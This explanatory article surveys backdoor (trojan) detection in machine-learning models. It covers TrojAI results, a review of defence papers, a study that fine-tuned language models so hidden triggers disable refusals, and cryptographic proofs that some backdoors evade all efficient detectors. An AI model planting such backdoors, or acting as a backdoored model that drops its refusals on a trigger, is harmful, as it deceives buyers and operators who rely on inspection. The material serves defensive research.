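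A natural trojan is a weakness that acts like a backdoor even though no one planted it, so a flawed model can be hard to distinguish from an attacked one. If a detector finds a small change to the input that reliably produces the wrong answer, it has found a real weakness, whatever the cause. NIST would still record a false positive if the model was labeled clean.

The evaluators looked for natural trojans among the clean models that detectors most often got wrong. They took each team's best detector in 12 rounds and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors had flagged. This gave them 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%.

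These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest, though not in every round. Yet the evaluation team had used adversarial training partly to prevent this kind of confusion. In one language round, half of the suspicious models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, out of 11 possible datasets. The models may have learned shortcuts from the reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

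As a more direct test, the evaluators searched a round of traffic-sign classifiers, both clean and backdoored, for patches that behaved like triggers. In some of the backdoored models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger's effect. Excluding those cases, patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model. They report that no such patch of the planted triggers' size and position worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's scores. Their evidence supports this for one image round, but a patch that works even half the time would still be a good reason not to use the classifier in a car.

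Natural trojans can also involve properties that no patch search would find. To look for these, the evaluators compared a model's error rates on images of the same class with and without some property, such as cloud cover or the hour of the photograph. If the model gets a share p of n images wrong with the property and a share p′ of n′ images wrong without it, and p* is the error rate for all of them together, then

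z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*) · (1/n + 1/n′) )

With 30 errors in one group of 100 images and 15 in another, the pooled error rate p* is 0.225 and z is about 2.5, which is larger than chance would usually produce. On a satellite-image classifier, the z-score for military facilities reached an absolute value of 14.3 when the evaluators compared photographs taken between eight and nine in the morning with those from the rest of the day. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the z-score, but hardly enough to explain a value that large. The study did not test whether models with more such weaknesses also produce more false positives.

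Much less is known about natural trojans in language models. The TrojAI study on the subject examined attention in models with planted backdoors and left natural ones for later work.

### What 183 papers left out

Outside TrojAI, researchers have rarely tested their methods on the same models. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. The papers cover methods for cleaning training data and removing backdoors as well as detecting them. The field grew from three papers in 2020 to 51 in 2023, but researchers did not settle on a common way to test a defence.

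Researchers evaluated over 73% of the defences on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which is harder. Most tests used conspicuous patches and poisoned examples with false labels, and few included hard-to-see triggers or poisoned examples whose labels look correct. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they seldom reported how much time or memory the defence needed.

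Many papers also reported too little about what a defence does when there is no attack. This may be the most serious omission for a buyer. Most models on offer are presumably clean, so the buyer will mainly see how the defence affects clean models, including its false alarms.

Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments covering 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets of increasing difficulty. The same defence could do well in one setting and badly in another, and results on easy datasets did not carry over to hard ones. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, selected defences did substantially worse than their published results suggested.

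This does not make the original results wrong. Abad and colleagues were able to reproduce the methods they selected, and they credit the original researchers for that. About 80% of the papers came with source code, which made this check possible. But readers can't tell which detector is better if, for example, one catches 95% of backdoors in digit classifiers and the other catches 85% in ImageNet classifiers.

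### Side effects in backdoored language models

Tests on easy backdoors also leave unclear whether a detector has found the backdoor or a side effect of a clumsy attack. Hughes and colleagues examined this in a 2026 study posted on LessWrong, an online forum. They backdoored a few hundred language models by ordinary fine-tuning. The triggers made some models stop refusing harmful requests and changed the sentiment of others' answers.

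They compared these models with versions fine-tuned on clean data, using four standard benchmarks. On Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

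A backdoor can therefore change a model's accuracy on some benchmarks, but the change would be hard to use for detection. Some backdoored models scored higher on TruthfulQA and others scored lower, so neither a high nor a low score is suspicious in itself. Even an examiner with a clean version for comparison would have to allow for harmless fine-tuning, which may well change TruthfulQA scores too.

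As another side effect, many of the models became easier to manipulate in general. The researchers tried a prepared list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on each model. In most cases the planted trigger was among the most effective, but many other tokens also stopped the model from refusing. In one four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. An examiner could easily have seen that something was wrong with that model but picked the wrong trigger.

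Hughes and colleagues point out that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass ordinary checks, since otherwise nobody would use it. Many of their own models might not pass. A detector that fails on such models will probably fail on more careful attacks too, but one that succeeds may only have detected damage to the model rather than the backdoor itself. This distinction applies to most tests of detectors.

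### When backdoored models are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. That proportion is efficient for measuring a detector, but the odds are very different for a buyer choosing from a public collection. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so suppose it is one in 1,000. If a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones scans 100,000 models, it will flag about 95 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones.

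| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models have a backdoor, which is under 2%. In a collection where half the models were backdoored, 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would have one. Its AUC would be the same in both collections, because AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are.

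A flagged model is still about 19 times as likely to be backdoored as a model picked at random, and only about one in 19,000 of the models that passed has a backdoor. That may be enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to accuse a developer of planting a backdoor.

A second detector could narrow the list. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag about 90 backdoored and 250 clean models, and 27% of the remaining flags would be correct. TrojAI's results cast doubt on that independence. When half or more of the teams' best detectors flag the same clean model, another detector may well make the same mistake.

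The other remedy is a much lower false positive rate. For half of the flags in this example to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 clean models. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to run the detector on about 3,150 clean models with no false alarms. The largest test set among those 12 TrojAI rounds had 252.

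## What theory says cannot be detected

Testing a detector on more models would give a better estimate of its error rates, but only for the kinds of backdoor in those models. Cryptographers have studied the harder question of whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical detector would find, including detectors not yet invented. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines such backdoors and proves that they are possible for some kinds of model.

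Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a set of applications. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

### Undetectability as a game

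The definition can be pictured as a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or uses the attacker's training method. The tester receives the finished model and must work out which happened. The tester may know how the attacker's method works, but not the secret key. The tester's advantage is

advantage = | Pr[ answers "backdoored" | backdoored model ] − Pr[ answers "backdoored" | honest model ] |

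This advantage is the absolute value of Youden's J. A tester who catches 60% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and wins 55% of games, compared with 50% for guessing.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which the attacker can raise to make detection harder. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. If n is 100, a tester that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that tries all 2ⁿ possible keys needs about 10³⁰. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

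Training involves random choices, so honest training can produce many different models. The game therefore compares two distributions of models, and the tester sees a single model drawn from one of them. The tester is in the same position as a buyer who has no clean copy for comparison.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably change accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weak form of undetectability for testers who see only averages such as accuracy. Black-box undetectability is stronger, and white-box undetectability is stronger still because it holds even for testers who can see the weights.

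### Testers with unlimited computing power

These definitions limit the tester's computing power. The honest and backdoored distributions may differ a great deal, as long as finding the difference would take too long. This is computational undetectability. Statistical undetectability requires the distributions themselves to be nearly the same, so extra computing power doesn't help. The usual measure of the difference is total variation distance:

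d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_x | P(x) − Q(x) |

Suppose a network's weights can have only three patterns:

| Weight pattern | Honest training | Backdoored training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05. The best test is to answer "backdoored" whenever pattern C appears, which catches 25% of backdoored models and flags 20% of honest ones. Its advantage is 0.05, the same as the distance. No test can do better, so even a tester with unlimited computing power wins at most 52.5% of games.

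Even when the distance is small, a tester can be certain in a few cases. If 5% of backdoored models had a mark that no honest model has, the distance could still be only 0.05, but a tester who saw the mark would know the model was backdoored. Weak evidence can also add up over many models, though this doesn't help a buyer who has only one. If a trainer backdoors either all of 1,000 models or none of them, a tester can expect to see pattern C about 250 times in one case and 200 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

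### The 2022 proofs

The black-box proof by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, without the backdoor's key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. It holds for any classifier, however it was trained, and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof does not rule out detecting the backdoor by inspecting the network itself.

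The white-box proofs cover two much simpler kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through random cosine functions and trains only the weights that combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In these proofs, the tester can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used.

In both proofs, a successful detector would break a cryptographic or mathematical assumption. For example, suppose experts believe that no efficient method can tell a completely random list of numbers from one with a hidden pattern. The proof gives a quick way to convert each list into a model, so that a random list produces an honest model and a patterned list produces a backdoored one. Anyone who had an efficient detector with an advantage of 0.1 could then classify a list by converting it and running the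 detector on the resulting model. They would be right 55% of the time, which the assumption rules out.

For random Fourier features, the puzzle is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also assume these problems are hard when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers. For the hidden-layer networks, the assumption is that it is infeasible to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of connections. Either assumption could turn out to be false, and the corresponding proof would then no longer apply.

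The argument does not depend on how a detector works. Michael Kim, one of the researchers, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the backdoors are undetectable to existing strategies and "even ones that could be developed in the future". But the headline is true only of black-box testing, because the 2022 proofs for white-box testing cover just the two simple kinds of model.

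The white-box backdoors also have weaknesses. Anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on others, so an operator who identified one could use it to help find the rest. Later researchers found that an outsider without the key can produce misleading inputs at least as strong as those from the random Fourier backdoor, so that backdoor gives its owner no special power, even if it is undetectable.

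The proofs still create a problem for certifying that a model resists adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced models that small input changes could not fool. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these models, the key holder could change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly, yet no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a robust one.

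### Deep networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to some deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The networks are feedforward, so data passes through the layers in one direction, and they must meet three conditions:

- The first layer combines n input numbers into a smaller number of outputs, m, using random weights that training never changes.
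- The remaining layers do not stretch or shrink the distances between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Any efficient training method for these networks has a backdoored version whose distribution of models is within a total variation distance of about √(m/n) of the honest one, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If n is 1,000,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.01, and even a tester with unlimited computing power would correctly guess whether a model is backdoored at most about 50.5% of the time. The guarantee is weaker with less compression. If n is 1,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.32.

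Bogdanov and colleagues also found a quick test that comes close to this limit: summing the squares of the first layer's weights, which gives the square of the Frobenius norm used in weight analysis. In the example with a million inputs, the sum for honest models averages 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The average for backdoored models is only about 100 lower, so the test is almost useless on a single model. Its advantage is still not negligible under the 2022 definition. The new result therefore covers more powerful testers but allows them a slightly larger advantage.

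The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one to which the model responds almost identically. This differs from a trigger that produces a chosen label. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that someone could use the backdoor to create false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems.

Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody can find them efficiently. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a pair by trying every possibility, but the pair wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it, so even this tester can't detect the backdoor reliably. A dishonest trainer differs mainly in knowing where to find a pair, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights. An honest trainer could use the same technique to prove later that they had trained the model.

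Many standard networks do not meet the three conditions, because their first layers are trained or because they have a different structure. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) therefore studied ResNet18 and a vision transformer, two widely used image classifiers. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoors are undetectable in practice. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, which nobody has. They tried several existing defences, including Neural Cleanse and pruning, and report that none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

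This evidence is much weaker than a proof, because the loss of accuracy is sometimes large enough to detect. In one ResNet18 test on images of tissue, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, though the transformer's accuracy never fell by more than three points. Eggen and colleagues call the losses minimal, but a tester with a few honestly trained models for comparison would notice a nine-point drop. Their claim applies only to customers who cannot train such models.

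The effect of the backdoors also varied. For one trigger on blood-cell images, the transformer gave the attacker's label to 89% of triggered images when it had the backdoor and 0% when it didn't. But for a trigger meant to make cars look like trucks, the figures were 95% and 91%, so the altered image accounted for nearly all of the effect.

A proof can also depend on an unusual definition of an honest model. Eggen and colleagues describe a proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image classifiers, in which the honest model has random noise added to its weights. A buyer who expected an unaltered model might find the noise itself suspicious. A proof by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers some language models requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

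| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and outputs, limited computing power | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data, limited computing power | Random Fourier features; networks with one random hidden layer | Lattice problems or finding hidden groups is hard |
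| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights, unlimited computing power | Deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions | Proof without a cryptographic assumption |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weights, but no clean models | ResNet18 and a vision transformer | Conjecture and tests of existing defences |

### Recognising a triggered input

An operator has an opportunity that a buyer lacks, because the attacker must eventually supply the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is enough to expose it. They use another game:

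1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a source of inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender has white-box access.

Without the random trigger, the defender's task could be impossible. Suppose every model in a class answers "yes" to exactly one input in a million. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could pick an f that answers "yes" to the trigger and an f* that answers "yes" to some other input. In both versions of the game, the defender would almost always see an ordinary member of the class answering "no" to a random input, and so could not tell the two versions apart.

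With a random trigger, an unlimited defender's chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class of models is. Flexibility is measured by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for models that answer "yes" to numbers above some threshold and "no" to the rest, because they can label a single number either way but can't answer "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger.

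Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is either one half or 1 minus a constant multiple of d · ε, whichever is larger. The defence therefore works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d. This means that a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to recognise once its trigger appears, because it requires a more unusual exception in the model's behaviour.

The defender can exploit this by labeling a set of random inputs with the suspect model, training a new model on the results, and comparing the two models' answers on the incoming input. The random inputs seldom include any that the backdoor affects, so the new model is unlikely to learn it. The defender repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, sets of about 200,000 inputs and enough repetitions give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of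 winning. For a large neural network, d can be in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The version of this strategy that works for every class takes exponential time, but the strategy can be made efficient for classes that can be learned efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues also consider the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which can represent any efficient computation on yes-or-no inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class, even when given the triggered input. Neural networks can represent these circuits, so no efficient check can protect every possible network. A check might still work on the networks that ordinary training produces.

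Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree runs each input through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives about one input in a billion. Even with 1,000 such leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches any of them. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a leaf this deep, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that takes too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

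Counting the questions checks how the model reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection does. But unusual activity is sometimes harder to see. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives only common combinations of values, even on the trigger, so a detector that examined each step separately would find nothing wrong. They suggest that rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form might expose the backdoor.

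### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor that they cannot detect. It compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and a user does not trust its answer to 3 + 4. The user picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8, which gives 1, and 4 − 8, which gives 6. The user then asks for 1 + 6 and gets 7, the answer to the original question. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 3 + 4 would not have changed this result.

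The same method works with larger numbers when errors are scattered at random, and the user doesn't need to know where the errors are. If the program is wrong on 15% of questions, all three of its answers are right about 61% of the time. After 101 repetitions with different random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

A similar method works for predictions if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and a model predicts £240,000 for an 80-square-metre house and £360,000 for a 120-square-metre house. A 100-square-metre house should then cost £300,000, whatever the model predicts for it directly. The actual method for linear rules uses random but related queries, each of which looks like an ordinary input. The backdoor affects few ordinary inputs, so it probably affects none of the queries.

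*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves guarantees for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and there its method corrects one prediction at a time. It can also produce a whole clean model for yes-or-no functions dominated by a few simple patterns, such as functions that depend on only a few inputs. All the methods need only black-box access.

These assumptions concern the true answers, not the suspect model, so an attacker can't break them by altering the model. The attacker may also choose the trigger, which Christiano and colleagues do not allow. The method guarantees that the cleaned prediction is about the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that predictions are accurate on average, but not that any particular prediction is correct. Nobody has shown that the contents of photographs or the right replies to questions follow rules this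 simple.

Another way to neutralise a backdoor is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works if the true answers change smoothly and the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

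### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results show that a capable attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in certain models, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral signatures can find traces of it. The theorems are therefore consistent with the fact that weight classifiers and other detectors have succeeded on poisoned models.

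Checking the training process could also prevent some of these backdoors, if the check covers the random numbers. In the white-box proofs of 2022, the dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues likewise change only how the trainer generates the first layer's random weights. An auditor who repeated such a run with the trainer's own random numbers would get the same backdoored model and approve it.

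The customer could supply the random numbers instead, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues propose that the trainer derive the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, which also removes most of the trainer's choice over the random numbers. But these remedies assume that the customer knows which training method to ask for. If the customer is paying for the provider's expertise as well as its computers, the provider also chooses the method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

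Training records might help with checks at run time too. In the proof that no efficient defender can protect all circuits, the defender sees only the finished model and the input. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who also knew a secret value used to build the model could easily recognise the trigger. They propose studying games in which the defender learns more about how the attacker made the model, to see whether efficient detection becomes possible.
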